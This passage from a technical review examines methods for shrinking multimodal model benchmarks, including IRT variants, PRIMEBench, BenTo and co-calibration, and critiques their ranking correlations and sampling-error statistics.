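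The second version, M3IRT, keeps the four abilities separate and gives each item its own weight for each one:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = a_base·θ_base + v·a_image·θ_image + t·a_text·θ_text + v·t·a_cross·θ_cross − b(v,t)

The published equation has minus signs in front of the image, text and cross-modal abilities, which would mean that more capable models do worse. This is presumably a misprint, so the formula above uses plus signs.

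Both versions choose items adaptively. M2IRT picks the item with the most Fisher information about the model's overall ability. M3IRT measures four abilities, so its Fisher information is a four-by-four matrix, and it picks the item that most increases the determinant of the accumulated matrix. The determinant stays small while any of the four abilities is poorly measured, so this rule discourages long runs of items that test the same ability.

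### The test with faulty items

For the contamination test described in the previous section, Uebayashi and colleagues added 900 faulty items to the 900 original MMMU items. Of the faulty items, 300 had the wrong image, 300 had the wrong text, and 300 had an image, text and options that each came from a different question. They held out one model at a time, fitted the method on the others and compared the resulting ranking with the original benchmark's ranking.

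In the best cases, M2IRT reached a correlation of 0.9 with 3% of MMMU, and M3IRT with 1% of SEED-Bench. MathVista was harder. According to the main text, M3IRT needs 30% of it to reach 0.9, but the detailed results already show 0.92 at 10%. The table shows all three benchmarks at 10%.

| Benchmark | Correlation: M2IRT | M3IRT | Random | Faulty items chosen: M2IRT | M3IRT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
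| MMMU | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 3.8% | 9.1% | 31% |
| MathVista | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 29% |
| SEED-Bench | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 4.5% | 14% | 34% |

M2IRT and M3IRT are both very good at avoiding faulty items, but this does not guarantee a good ranking of the models. On MathVista, M2IRT chose almost no faulty items and still ranked the models worse than a random sample in which 29% were faulty. M3IRT beat random sampling there by only 0.03, and merely matched it when half of the items were used. Which version works better also depends on the benchmark, and a developer would not know beforehand which to choose.

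Half of the items are supposed to be faulty, so about half of a random sample should be too, but the reported share is about 30%. The test may have been less contaminated than described, or the count may leave out some faulty items.

A further experiment shows why agreement with the original ranking is a poor measure of how well a method removes faulty questions. On a set of yes/no questions drawn from VQAv2 and from photographs taken by visually impaired people, both methods again chose fewer faulty items than the alternatives, but their rankings agreed less with the original. Uebayashi and colleagues suspect that the original set contains many poor questions, so a method that avoids them produces a different ranking, as the better test did for models A and B above. But a method that ranked models badly would also agree less with the original, so the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish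 the two cases.

### Do the four parts mean what their names suggest?

The split into abilities is less convincing than the rankings. M3IRT gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a cross-modal ability of 0 on MMMU, 0.61 on MathVista and 2.0 on SEED-Bench, the highest value any model received. On MMMU, it ranks the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B above every other model in total ability, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. Although the benchmarks test different things, a model that integrates images and text well on one should have at least some of that ability on another. The method probably does not reliably identify which of the four parts accounts for a correct answer.

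Uebayashi and colleagues also compared the item estimates with people's answers. Nine crowd workers answered 200 items per benchmark with both the image and the text, with the image only, and with the text only. If cross-modal difficulty measures what it is intended to measure, people should benefit most from having both inputs on the items where it is high. The correlation between estimated cross-modal difficulty and this benefit, measured against the average of the two single-input formats, was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista.

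Only the SEED-Bench result is useful for judging the method. On MathVista, the workers got just 23% of the items right with both inputs, which is less than they averaged with only one. People who understand a question should not do worse when they see all of it, so many of these answers were probably careless or guesses. The 41% accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, is also low. Experts might agree with the estimates more closely, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

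### The cost of four formats

Fitting these models takes four runs per item instead of one, although the runs without an image need less computation. To reduce the computation, Uebayashi and colleagues fitted both versions on 10% of the possible pairs of a model and an MMMU item. With 3% of the items, M3IRT still reached a correlation above 0.84. They add the 10% and the 3% and conclude that the comparison needs 13% of the computation of a full evaluation.

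This seems to hold only if the full evaluation also uses four formats. Compared with an ordinary evaluation, in which each model answers each item once, the 10% would be equivalent to up to 40%. A developer who uses the subset for many future models would make up for that extra work, but a one-off comparison might save little.

### Adding information from the items themselves

M3IRT learns about items only from models' answers, so its estimates depend on which models took part. If none of them can read molecular diagrams, an item with such a diagram will look different from how it would look to a chemist. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, try to correct for this with a method called structure-response co-calibration. (This is a third group, separate from the two led by other Zhangs in earlier sections.)

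They first estimate from each item's content and reference answer how much the image and the text reveal about the answer. The estimate has four parts: information that both inputs contain (R), information only in the image (Uᵥ), information only in the text (Uₜ), and information that appears only when the two are combined (S). These add up as follows:

- information from the image = R + Uᵥ
- information from the text = R + Uₜ
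- information from both together = R + Uᵥ + Uₜ + S

The method turns these amounts into a profile, four shares that add up to 1. It then fits a model much like M3IRT to the answers of 14 VLMs in the four formats, using the content estimates as a starting point for each item's parameters. The quantity it minimises is

prediction error + (λ/J) × Σ wⱼ × KL(content profile of item j ‖ final profile of item j)

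Here J is the number of items, λ sets the overall strength of the second term, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the final profile departs from the content profile. The weight wⱼ is close to zero when the four shares of the content profile are nearly equal, so an unclear estimate has little influence and the final profile depends mainly on the models' answers.

The final profile comes from the predicted accuracy of an average model in each format. The share for the text, for example, depends on how much better the model does with text only than with image only or with neither. The largest share determines the item's category. Of the two made-up items above, the first would fall into the combination category and the second into the text category.

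To test the categories, Zhang and colleagues collected human labels for 1,000 items each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. They kept only items that most annotators could solve with both the image and the question. Five people then tried each item with only the image and answer options, and five with only the question and options. An item counts as redundant if most people solved it with either input alone, such as a question about the capital of Wyoming beside a map with Wyoming highlighted. "What colour is the sidewalk?" needs only the text, because most people guess grey. A question about the colour of the chair next to the blue couch requires both the image and the text.

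| Method | Average agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Content estimate only | 34.6% |
| Differences in raw accuracy between formats | 41.5% |
| Standard IRT | 46.2% |
| M3IRT | 55.8% |
| Structure-response co-calibration | 61.3% |

The gain over M3IRT is 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 6.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. Averaging the content profile with M3IRT's profile gave at most 53%, lower than M3IRT alone. Even the best method disagrees with the human label on almost four items in ten. The labels are uncertain too, because annotators agreed only moderately when they had a single input. Whether someone can answer from the text also depends on what they know.

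The benefit for ranking models is smaller. In a contamination test like that of Uebayashi and colleagues, the new method did best on MMMU with subsets of 10% or more, but it was about level with M3IRT on ScienceQA, and both did well on SEED-Bench. The new method's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted both methods on only four or six VLMs, M3IRT's agreement with the human labels fell noticeably, while the new method's agreement stayed closer to its level with the full set of models. That could offset some of the extra runs needed to test every item in four formats.

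The categories also applied to models that were not used to fit them. Zhang and colleagues left out either all Qwen or all Ministral models when fitting, then tested the omitted family on ScienceQA and SEED-Bench. On items labelled as needing both inputs, the omitted models were 11 to 23 points more accurate with both than with the better single input.

A vision test should exclude items that people or models can solve from the text alone, whether or not the image alone would also be enough. The four-way agreement does not measure how well the method finds these items. A developer who only wants to exclude them needs the text-only run but not the image-only run, so a fair comparison would test the new method against a carefully chosen text-only threshold on the same human labels.

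## Can whole benchmarks be dropped too?

Leaving out entire benchmarks saves developers the work of setting up data, prompts and scoring, as well as the time to run the items. It can also make the average fairer. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* points out that averaging overlapping benchmarks gives extra weight to the abilities they share. Of the 43 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues used, three test captioning and only one tests commonsense knowledge, so captioning counts three times as much as commonsense knowledge in a plain mean.

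Their method, PRIMEBench, drops both benchmarks and items, in three stages that follow the cleaning.

| Step | What is left | Items left | Share of the original items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 43 benchmarks | 386,324 | |
| Cleaning | 43 benchmarks | 270,408 | 30.0% |
| Stage 1: one representative per category | 18 categories | 222,376 | 12.4% |
| Stage 2: item selection | 18 categories | 11,498 | 54.6% |
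| Stage 3: category selection | 5 categories | 9,377 | 0.5% |

### Stage 1: a representative for each category

The 18 categories follow the groupings in technical reports on recent VLMs. The representative of each category is the benchmark whose scores for the 30 models correlate best with the category mean. For example, MMMU represents academic knowledge, with a correlation of 0.941.

The median correlation over the 18 categories is 0.925, but three categories contain only one benchmark and so automatically score 1.000. Eight categories fall below 0.90. If a representative's correlation is below 0.95, the method adds items from the category's other benchmarks, starting with those with the highest variance, until the combined pool reaches 0.95. If the pool never reaches 0.95, the method keeps the additions that gave the highest correlation.

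| Category | Representative | Its items | Correlation alone | Items added | Correlation with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge | MMMU | 632 | 0.941 | 5 | 0.951 |
| Hallucination detection | AMBER | 1,004 | 0.699 | 709 | 0.947 |
| Visual reasoning | VQAv2 | 139,005 | 0.758 | 1,656 | 0.764 |
| Web and interface understanding | VisualWebBench | 308 | 0.794 | 37,414 | 0.800 |

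The additions raise the median to 0.951, though six categories stay below the target. With them, "43 benchmarks to 18" overstates the reduction, because twelve categories borrow items from at least one other benchmark. The 18 pools therefore contain items from at least 30 of the original 43.

In the web category, most of the added items come from WebSRC, a collection of questions about web pages. The only other benchmark added, ScreenSpot, has 1,272 items, so WebSRC must account for at least 36,142 of the additions. WebSRC therefore makes up about 96% of the pool, and VisualWebBench, the category's representative, makes up less than 1%. The additions raised the correlation by only 0.006.

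This step appears to work best for hallucination detection, but the target there is the average of three benchmarks that barely agree with one another. A mixture of items from all three will come closer to that average whether or not the benchmarks measure a common ability. Ok and colleagues also score AMBER by object coverage, presumably the share of the objects in a picture that a model's description mentions, which rewards full descriptions without penalising invented objects. The cleaned version of POPE may no longer detect invented objects either, in which case HallusionBench would be the only benchmark in the category that could.

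Choosing the benchmark closest to the mean also tends to exclude unusual ones. BLINK, a test of visual perception, correlates at only 0.562 with the visual reasoning mean, so VQAv2 represents that category instead. In the physical AI audit, BLINK was the most distinct of 12 benchmarks, so unless its scores are noisy, it tests something the others don't. Zhang and colleagues, who compared four mathematics benchmarks, advise developers to pick the most strongly correlated benchmark to cover a field's core abilities with few resources, and a weakly correlated one to fill a gap.

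Dropping a benchmark is safer if another one gives the same ranking within different groups of models. *BenchScope* includes this check for two text-only benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro. Their correlation stayed high in all seven groups, from 0.883 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.971 within the Qwen family. PRIMEBench's 30 models are too few for a similar breakdown.

### Stage 2: scoring the items

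Stage 2 gives each category a budget of 5% of its items, but at least 100, or all of them if it has fewer. It divides the budget among the category's benchmarks in proportion to their size. Within each benchmark, k-means clustering groups items with similar images and questions, forming as many clusters as there are items to keep. The method then keeps the item with the highest score in each cluster. For items that are either right or wrong, the score is

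q = √M · x̄(1 − x̄) + α · δ

where δ = 1 − cos(text-only embedding, image-and-text embedding)

M is the number of models, x̄ is the share of them that answer the item correctly, and α is 0.187. The first term is the item's variance multiplied by √M. The second term uses δ, the cosine distance between an encoder's embeddings of the question with and without the image. Three made-up items show how the terms combine when M is 30.

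| Models that solve the item | δ | Variance term | Vision term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The vision term can determine the order of items with similar variance, such as the first two, but it can't make up for the low variance of an easy item like the third. Its influence also shrinks as the number of models, M, grows. Dividing the whole score by √M leaves the order of the items unchanged and gives the ordinary variance plus (α/√M) · δ. The weight on δ is then 0.034 with 30 models and about 0.011 with 265. The reasoning is that a variance estimated from only a few models is unreliable, so other information should count for more.

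A large δ shows that the image changes the encoder's representation, but the question may still be answerable without the image. A street photograph could move the vector for "What colour is the sidewalk?" a long way, even though most people would guess grey without seeing it. Removing the δ term changed the average correlation by at most 0.003, and most of the improvement over plain variance came from the clusters.

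The minimum of 100 items matters more for the final suite. Five per cent of the mathematics pool would be only 18 items, so the minimum raises the share kept to 27%. There is no maximum, and visual reasoning keeps 7,033 items.

### Stage 3: what dropping categories saves

The last stage tries all 8,568 ways of choosing five categories from 18. It keeps the set whose average score ranks the 30 models most similarly to the average over all 18 reduced categories. Ok and colleagues settled on five after examining the singular values of the category scores. The selected categories are academic knowledge, chart understanding, hallucination detection, visual reasoning, and web and interface understanding.

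Its ranking correlates at 0.988 with the ranking from all 18 reduced categories and at 0.959 with the ranking from the full cleaned benchmarks. With 30 models, these correlations correspond to typical errors of 1.3 and 2.5 places. Both correlations are inflated, because the same models' results were used to choose the items and categories.

The compressed suite has 97.6% fewer items than the original, but VQAv2 and WebSRC held 267,180 of the original items, or 69%. Cutting only those two to 5% of their size would have removed about two thirds of the original suite. The categories they dominate still account for 8,919 of the final 9,377 items, or 95%, which leaves 458 for the other three categories.

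The 13 categories that Stage 3 drops include mathematics, document understanding, text recognition, spatial reasoning and captioning, but they contain only 2,121 items in total. Keeping all 18 categories would still have removed 97.0% of the original items. If the original suite takes 300 GPU-hours and the dropped items take an average amount of time, dropping them saves about 1.6 GPU-hours, or around $3 at $2 an hour. The true saving is probably larger, since mathematics answers tend to be long and some of the dropped items need a language model to grade them. Even a saving of $30 would be a small part of the cost of developing a model.

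Larger savings were available elsewhere. Ok and colleagues also report the best sets of other sizes.

| Categories | Items | Correlation with the full cleaned benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,391 | 0.919 |
| 5 (released suite) | 9,377 | 0.959 |
| 8 | 1,136 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 9,882 | 0.958 |

The set of eight leaves out visual reasoning and web understanding. It covers three more categories than the released set of five, with about an eighth of the items. It also ranks the models equally well, since the difference between 0.959 and 0.962 is too small to matter, so a developer who wants a small suite has little reason to prefer the set of five. Ok and colleagues say their search maximises ranking fidelity for a given number of categories and doesn't try to minimise the number of items, and they suggest the set of eight to anyone who needs fewer items.

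The released suite also distributes its items inefficiently. Each of its five categories counts for a fifth of the final score, whether it has 100 items or 7,033. If a model gets half of the items right and we treat them as a random sample, the standard error is 5 points for a category with 100 items, 0.6 points for visual reasoning, which has 7,033, and about 1.6 points for the average over the five categories. Reducing visual reasoning and web understanding to 258 items each, the size of the chart category, would cut the suite from 9,377 items to 974 and raise the standard error of the average only to about 1.8 points.

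The same change would make room for the missing categories. Image understanding, the third-largest category after Stage 2, has 437 items. If the two largest were cut to that size, all 18 categories would total 3,453 items, about 37% of the released suite. This design still has to be tested for how well it ranks models.

### Is the loss of coverage worth it?

Stage 3 is useful because five categories are simpler to set up than 18 and give nearly the same ranking. The ranking depends little on which categories remain, at least when models differ widely. On 231 models from the OpenVLM Leaderboard, the best five of 14 benchmarks reach a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from all 14, and random sets of five average 0.962. In the table above, academic knowledge is the only category that appears in all four sets. Other categories can therefore give similar rankings, and the selection is weak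 evidence of which abilities matter most.

Developers might also be able to estimate the missing scores. *SimBA* (2025) describes using regression to predict a model's scores on the remaining datasets from its scores on a small set, with very small errors on the benchmarks tested. For VLMs, Ok and colleagues predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on 13 or 14 others. When they trained the predictor on the largest available groups of models, the average error was about 4 points for MMT-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and 10 for TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. An error of 10 points is too large for a developer choosing a model to read signs. These predictions used full benchmarks, so predictions from small subsets would probably be worse.

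More importantly, a prediction can only reflect how abilities usually go together. If a new model is good at charts but unexpectedly bad at handwriting, its scores in the five categories probably won't reveal it. Ok and colleagues warn that a compact suite can lead people to focus on familiar abilities and shouldn't replace a comprehensive evaluation when the stakes are high, so they let users stop at an earlier stage.

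*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) shortens an agent benchmark without dropping any of the abilities it tests. The subset has five tasks from each of the benchmark's eight dimensions and needs 17% of the runs of the full evaluation. Its ranking of the 25 entries has a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the full evaluation's ranking. Any balanced subset of that size keeps most of the order, so careful selection improves the ranking only a little, though it does make the scores more accurate.

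The same benchmark shows why low value for ranking is a poor reason to drop an ability. At least 95% of the entries pass each of 28 tasks, and 26 of those tasks test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. Selection by variance would discard these tasks first because they barely affect the ranking, but a developer would still want to know if the next agent failed them.

For PRIMEBench, dropping whole categories doesn't seem worth the lost coverage. Stage 3 saves few items, and on held-out models the correlation falls from 0.956 with all 18 reduced categories to 0.892 with five. Stopping after Stage 2 and shrinking the two largest categories would save more items and keep every category.

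### Choosing whole tasks for other models

Researchers have also tried dropping whole datasets in other fields. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) selects datasets by general properties, such as size, without using any model results. In time series classification, where models label sequences of measurements, the model ranking on five of 112 datasets had a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. Several selection methods beat random choice there and on a set of 57 language tasks. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, the improvement over random choice was small and usually not statistically significant. Because the benefit varies, selection methods need to be compared with random choice on each new suite.

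Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BenTo*, select whole tasks for text-only models by measuring how well examples from one task help with another. On MMLU, they treat each of the 57 subjects as a task and proceed as follows:

1. Put five solved examples from subject i in front of the questions from subject j, and measure one model's accuracy. Repeat with ten random draws of examples and average the results.
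2. Subtract the average accuracy on subject j over all sources of examples, because some subjects are simply easier.
3. Treat two subjects as similar if their examples help or hinder the same other subjects.
4. Use facility location, the rule that looks for a close representative of every item, to choose the subjects to keep.

The distance between subjects i and j is √(Σₖ(Aᵢₖ − Aⱼₖ)²), where Aᵢⱼ is the adjusted accuracy from step 2. Zhao and colleagues describe two versions of the method. BenTo-sim uses the similarities as they are, while BenTo-le first transforms them so that close neighbours count more and distant ones less.

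BenTo-le estimated full MMLU scores with a relative error of 2.9% using three subjects, which contain 5.8% of the questions. Three randomly chosen subjects gave an error of 14.4%. Across 14 models, the estimates differ from the full scores by 1.1 points on average and 3.8 at most, and only two neighbouring models swap places in the ranking. But the models' full scores range from 25% to 80%, so most of them are easy to rank.

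The error doesn't fall steadily as the number of subjects grows.

| Subjects kept | Random | BenTo-le | BenTo-sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% | 5.1% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 14.4% | 2.9% | 17.7% |
| 6 | 11.0% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 16.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11.3% | 2.6% |

Each version does worse than random selection at some sizes. The 2.9% result comes from the better version at its best size, and a developer without the full scores wouldn't know which version and size to pick. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BenTo-le suits small selections and BenTo-sim larger ones, which fits the table only roughly.

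BenTo needs only one model to measure the similarities, unlike methods that rely on a large score matrix. But that model must answer all of MMLU 570 times, once for each of ten draws from each of the 57 sources. Zhao and colleagues used Llama-2-13B, and their main experiments took about three days on four A100 GPUs. Phi-2, a much smaller model, gave similar measurements, with a correlation of 0.93, so the method could need less computation. Applying it to VLMs would usually require several images in each prompt, which adds computation and calls for a model that handles multiple images well.

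Sampling questions from every subject can be as accurate as dropping subjects. When Zhao and colleagues randomly sampled 5% of the questions from all 57 subjects, the error was 2.9%. That matches BenTo's best result for three subjects, with slightly fewer questions and no loss of coverage. BenTo looked more useful at 0.7% of the questions, or about 100. Sampling from all subjects gave an error of 10.9%, while drawing the same number from 11 selected subjects gave 5.1%. But chance alone should produce an error of roughly 8% with 100 questions, so the 5.1% error is probably due partly to a lucky draw or to choosing the number of subjects after seeing the results.

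## How well do small subsets preserve model rankings?

A subset usually ranks the models used to choose it more accurately than it ranks new ones, because the selection fits coincidences in those models' answers. Testing on held-out models, which were not used in the selection, is fairer. PRIMEBench's correlation with the full ranking drops from 0.959 on the 30 models used to build it to 0.892 on held-out models.

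### Testing on held-out models

To get the second figure, Ok and colleagues split the 30 models at random into 15 build models and 15 held-out models. They chose the representatives, items and categories again using only the build models, then ranked the held-out models on the resulting subset. They averaged over 20 such splits. They repeated every step except the cleaning, which still used all 30 models.

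A correlation of 0.892 over 15 models corresponds to a typical error of two places in the ranking. The earlier figure of 0.959 corresponds to two and a half places, but in a list twice as long. Coincidences explain only part of the drop. Each build set also had only half as many models as the one used for the released suite, so the selection was based on less data. The released suite may therefore do somewhat better than 0.892 on new models.

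Most of the loss comes from dropping categories, as the table shows.

| What the suite keeps | Correlation on held-out models |
|---|---|
| All 18 categories, about 5% of their items | 0.956 |
| Five categories, all of their items | 0.901 |
| Five categories, about 5% of their items | 0.892 |

The last two rows are too close to separate. With five categories, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09 across splits, because different build models lead to different categories. Keeping 2%, 5% and 10% of the items gives correlations of 0.869, 0.892 and 0.866. The same noise probably explains the drop from 5% to 10%, since doubling the number of items should not make the ranking worse.

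### Comparing the selection methods

Ok and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing items from the same 18 category pools. They again chose items using half of the models and tested the choices on the other half. Within each category, they correlated the held-out models' scores on the chosen items with their scores on the whole pool, then averaged the correlations across categories. The pools were built using all 30 models, so this experiment tests only the choice of items from them.

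| How the method chooses items | 1% kept | 5% kept | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMEBench (high variance within clusters of similar content) | 0.902 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Anchor Points (clusters of similar answer patterns) | 0.904 | 0.920 | 0.944 |
| IRT | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.935 |
| Highest variance | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.944 |
| DatBench (point-biserial correlation) | 0.876 | 0.894 | 0.925 |
| DISCO (disagreement between models' answers) | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.876 |

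At 5%, PRIMEBench's correlation is 0.005 higher than that of Anchor Points. The standard deviation between splits is 0.01 to 0.03, and PRIMEBench came first in only 10 of the 20 splits. Its result also depends on the encoder used to produce the embeddings. On the four categories where Ok and colleagues tried other encoders, each alternative encoder lowered the correlation at 5% by 0.011 or 0.012, more than twice the lead over Anchor Points. This evidence gives a developer little reason to prefer either of the top two methods.

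PRIMEBench's advantage over plain variance is larger, at 0.019, but about two thirds of it comes from two categories. In hallucination detection, PRIMEBench has a correlation of 0.887, compared with 0.748 for variance, and in web understanding the figures are 0.936 and 0.852. Variance does better in four categories, including spatial reasoning, where PRIMEBench has its lowest correlation, 0.801.

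DISCO's figures are low partly because Ok and colleagues used a plain average for every method, whereas DISCO normally feeds the answers into a trained predictor. The table therefore compares only how the methods choose items, and leaves out later steps such as the score correction in tinyBenchmarks.

Most subsets in the "1% kept" column also contain more than 1% of their category's items, because PRIMEBench keeps at least 100 items per category and that minimum applies to 16 of the 18 categories. The column therefore mostly shows how well 100 items can rank 15 models within one category.

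The comparison has no random-sampling baseline, so the table does not show how much any of these methods improves on drawing items at random. The closest thing to one is a version of PRIMEBench that sorts the items into random groups instead of clusters of similar content. It reaches 0.914 with a 5% subset, but it still picks the highest-scoring item from each group.

### Why high correlations are easy to reach

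Joshi and colleagues object that rank correlation is too easy a test, and their objection applies to these 30 models too. On the full pool, Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 30 percentage points higher than Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model from the same developer, so almost any subset of items would rank those two correctly.

A simple formula shows how much the spread of the models matters. If S is the standard deviation of the models' full scores and e is the typical random error of a subset score, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is about

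S / √(S² + e²)

For models that get around 70% of the items right, e is 4.6 points with 100 random items and 1.4 points with 1,000. The table assumes that the models' errors are independent.

| Random items | Models spread widely (S = 15 points) | Models close together (S = 3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.90 |

The same 100 items give a high correlation for the first group of models and a low one for the second, although the scores are equally accurate in both groups. A high correlation therefore reflects the choice of models as much as the quality of the subset. The formula applies to correlations between scores, but rank correlations behave similarly.

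### Strong models need more items

Zhang and colleagues, who compared the four mathematics benchmarks, found this pattern in real VLM results. From each of 18 benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, they drew 100 random subsets at each of many sizes. They then compared the model ranking on each subset with the ranking on the full benchmark, separately for the 50 best and the 50 worst models.

The remaining items count as redundant once the average correlation reaches 0.95. By this rule, at least half of the items in most of the benchmarks are redundant for both groups. Ranking the best models takes clearly more items than ranking the worst, as the formula predicts if strong models have similar scores.

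Zhang and colleagues regard rankings that correlate above 0.95 as nearly identical. With 50 models, however, a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of four and a half places, which is good enough for a rough ordering but not for reliably identifying the best model. Averaging over 100 draws also hides the subsets that preserve rankings poorly, which matters because a developer uses only one subset.

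The share of redundant items varies between benchmarks. RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, needs nearly 80% of its items to preserve the ranking of the best 50 models, much more than the other benchmarks. This may be because it has only 765 items, so 80% is about 610, while half of AI2D is more than 1,500. Random error depends mainly on the number of items kept, so a percentage that works for a large benchmark can be far too low for a small one.

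Predicting absolute scores required over 90% of the items for both groups. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of R² = 0.95, so the subset had to explain 95% of the variation between models. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error must be no more than 1.1 points. Because this threshold is strict, the result is compatible with the finding that tinyBenchmarks estimates scores to within about 2 points from 100 items.

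Even so, 90% is more than expected from random error. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, about two thirds of the items should be enough for such models. The average includes small benchmarks such as MM-Vet, with 218 items, which would need a larger share. Zhang and colleagues may also have calculated R² from ranks instead of scores, since their description allows either. On ranks, R² equals 2ρ − 1, so the threshold would be a rank correlation of 0.975, and the result would not measure how well subsets preserve absolute scores.

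### Ranking variants of one model

Developers often compare versions of a single model, such as checkpoints saved during training, which differ much less than the models on a leaderboard. Ok and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-2B on ScienceQA with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In some sets, the variants had different learning rates, and in others they were checkpoints from one training run. They also repeated one set with a 3-billion-parameter model.

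They used the 30 original models to choose 100 items, so every variant was held out. They then compared the ranking on those items with the ranking on all 4,241 test items. The table shows five of the ten sets. "Stability" is how well the full test's ranking correlates with itself when the test items are resampled.

| Variants | Number | Stability of full test | Highest variance | PRIMEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
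| Wide range of learning rates | 8 | 1.00 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Narrow range of learning rates | 8 | 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.868 |
| Narrow range, more rates, second seed | 12 | 0.99 | 0.592 | 0.868 |
| Checkpoints spread over one run | 8 | 0.98 | 0.861 | 0.970 |
| Checkpoints from the end of one run | 8 | 0.62 | −0.252 | 0.540 |

Ok and colleagues draw no conclusions from sets with a stability below 0.90, which excludes the last row and one other. The checkpoints in the last row are so similar that even 4,241 items cannot rank them reliably, so no subset could be expected to.

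Over the eight stable sets, PRIMEBench averages 0.939, compared with 0.857 for variance. PRIMEBench leads in six sets, trails in one and is about level in one. The size of its lead is uncertain. When Ok and colleagues trained the same 12 variants with three random seeds, the lead ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. They call the comparison descriptive, partly because variants from the same run are not independent.

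The result is encouraging for developers choosing a learning rate, but there is again no random baseline, and the subset and the full test cover different material. The 100 items come from the 920 that remained after cleaning, whereas the full test includes thousands of questions that models can answer without an image. If a variant improves mainly on those questions, the two rankings should differ however well the 100 items are chosen.

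### Two sampling-error calculations

Chance affects these figures through the choice of models used to calculate a correlation and of items used to score each model.

ResampledBench's correlation of 0.969 over 27 models illustrates the first. If the models are a random sample from a larger population, the standard method is to transform the correlation, add a margin of error and transform back:

1. z = ½ ln((1 + 0.969) / (1 − 0.969)) = 2.08
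2. The standard error of z is 1/√(27 − 3) = 0.20, so the 95% range is 2.08 ± 0.40, or 1.68 to 2.48.
3. Converting these limits back to correlations gives roughly 0.93 to 0.99.

The lower limit corresponds to a typical error of about three places and the upper limit to about one. For PRIMEBench's 0.959 over 30 models, the same method gives a range of 0.91 to 0.98. These ranges are probably too narrow, because models from one family tend to make similar mistakes. Ten of PRIMEBench's 30 models belong to the Qwen family, so the full set provides less information than 30 unrelated models would.

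For the second source of chance, suppose that two models would score 70% and 72% on a full benchmark, and that a developer tests both on 1,000 random items. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 1,000) = 2.0 percentage points

The gap is about one standard error, so the subset would put the models in the wrong order about one time in six.

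Errors are rarely independent, because both models answer the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose that they differ on only 10% of the items, with the better model alone correct on 6% and the other alone correct on 4%. The remaining 90% do not affect the difference, and the standard error becomes

√((0.10 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 1.0 percentage point

The gap is now two standard errors, and the order would be wrong only about one time in 40. Two models should therefore always answer the same items. Developers who publish item-level results let others make this more precise comparison.

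The calculation treats the items as independent. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the diminishing returns of adding items, explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of items only if nothing but the models' ability links their answers. Real items often share an image, a topic or a template. If items came in groups of five about the same image, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, 1,000 items would give as much information about a model's ability as 556 independent ones. This matters for conclusions about new questions, but a developer who draws single items at random only to estimate the score on the full benchmark can still use the simple formula.

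### Which models can a subset tell apart?

The same reasoning suggests that a more useful measure than a correlation is how far apart two models' scores must be before a subset reliably puts them in the right order. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) calculate this for text-only models. They group pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, then find the smallest gap at which a subset orders at least 80% of the pairs correctly.

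They used four benchmarks and the published results of 366 or 470 models, depending on the benchmark. In the main experiments, they chose items using 300 models and tested on the rest, repeating this 50 times with new random splits. They compared four selection methods against two kinds of random sampling.

With ten items, Anchor Points, the best method, could reliably order only models that were at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and 6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The other methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, models had to be 12.5 points apart with ten items chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method, and 20 points apart with ten random items.

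The gap shrinks quickly as subsets grow. For tinyBenchmarks on BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the selection methods on the three larger benchmarks. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points had become the worst method. On MMLU-Pro, almost half of Anchor Points' 1,000 clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half of the benchmark, so a few chosen items had to represent many others.

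The sampling-error formula gives similar values for random items. A subset orders a pair of models correctly 80% of the time when the gap between them is 0.84 standard errors. The table applies this to models that get around 70% of the items right.

| Random items | Gap needed if errors are independent | Gap needed if the models differ on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
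| 250 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

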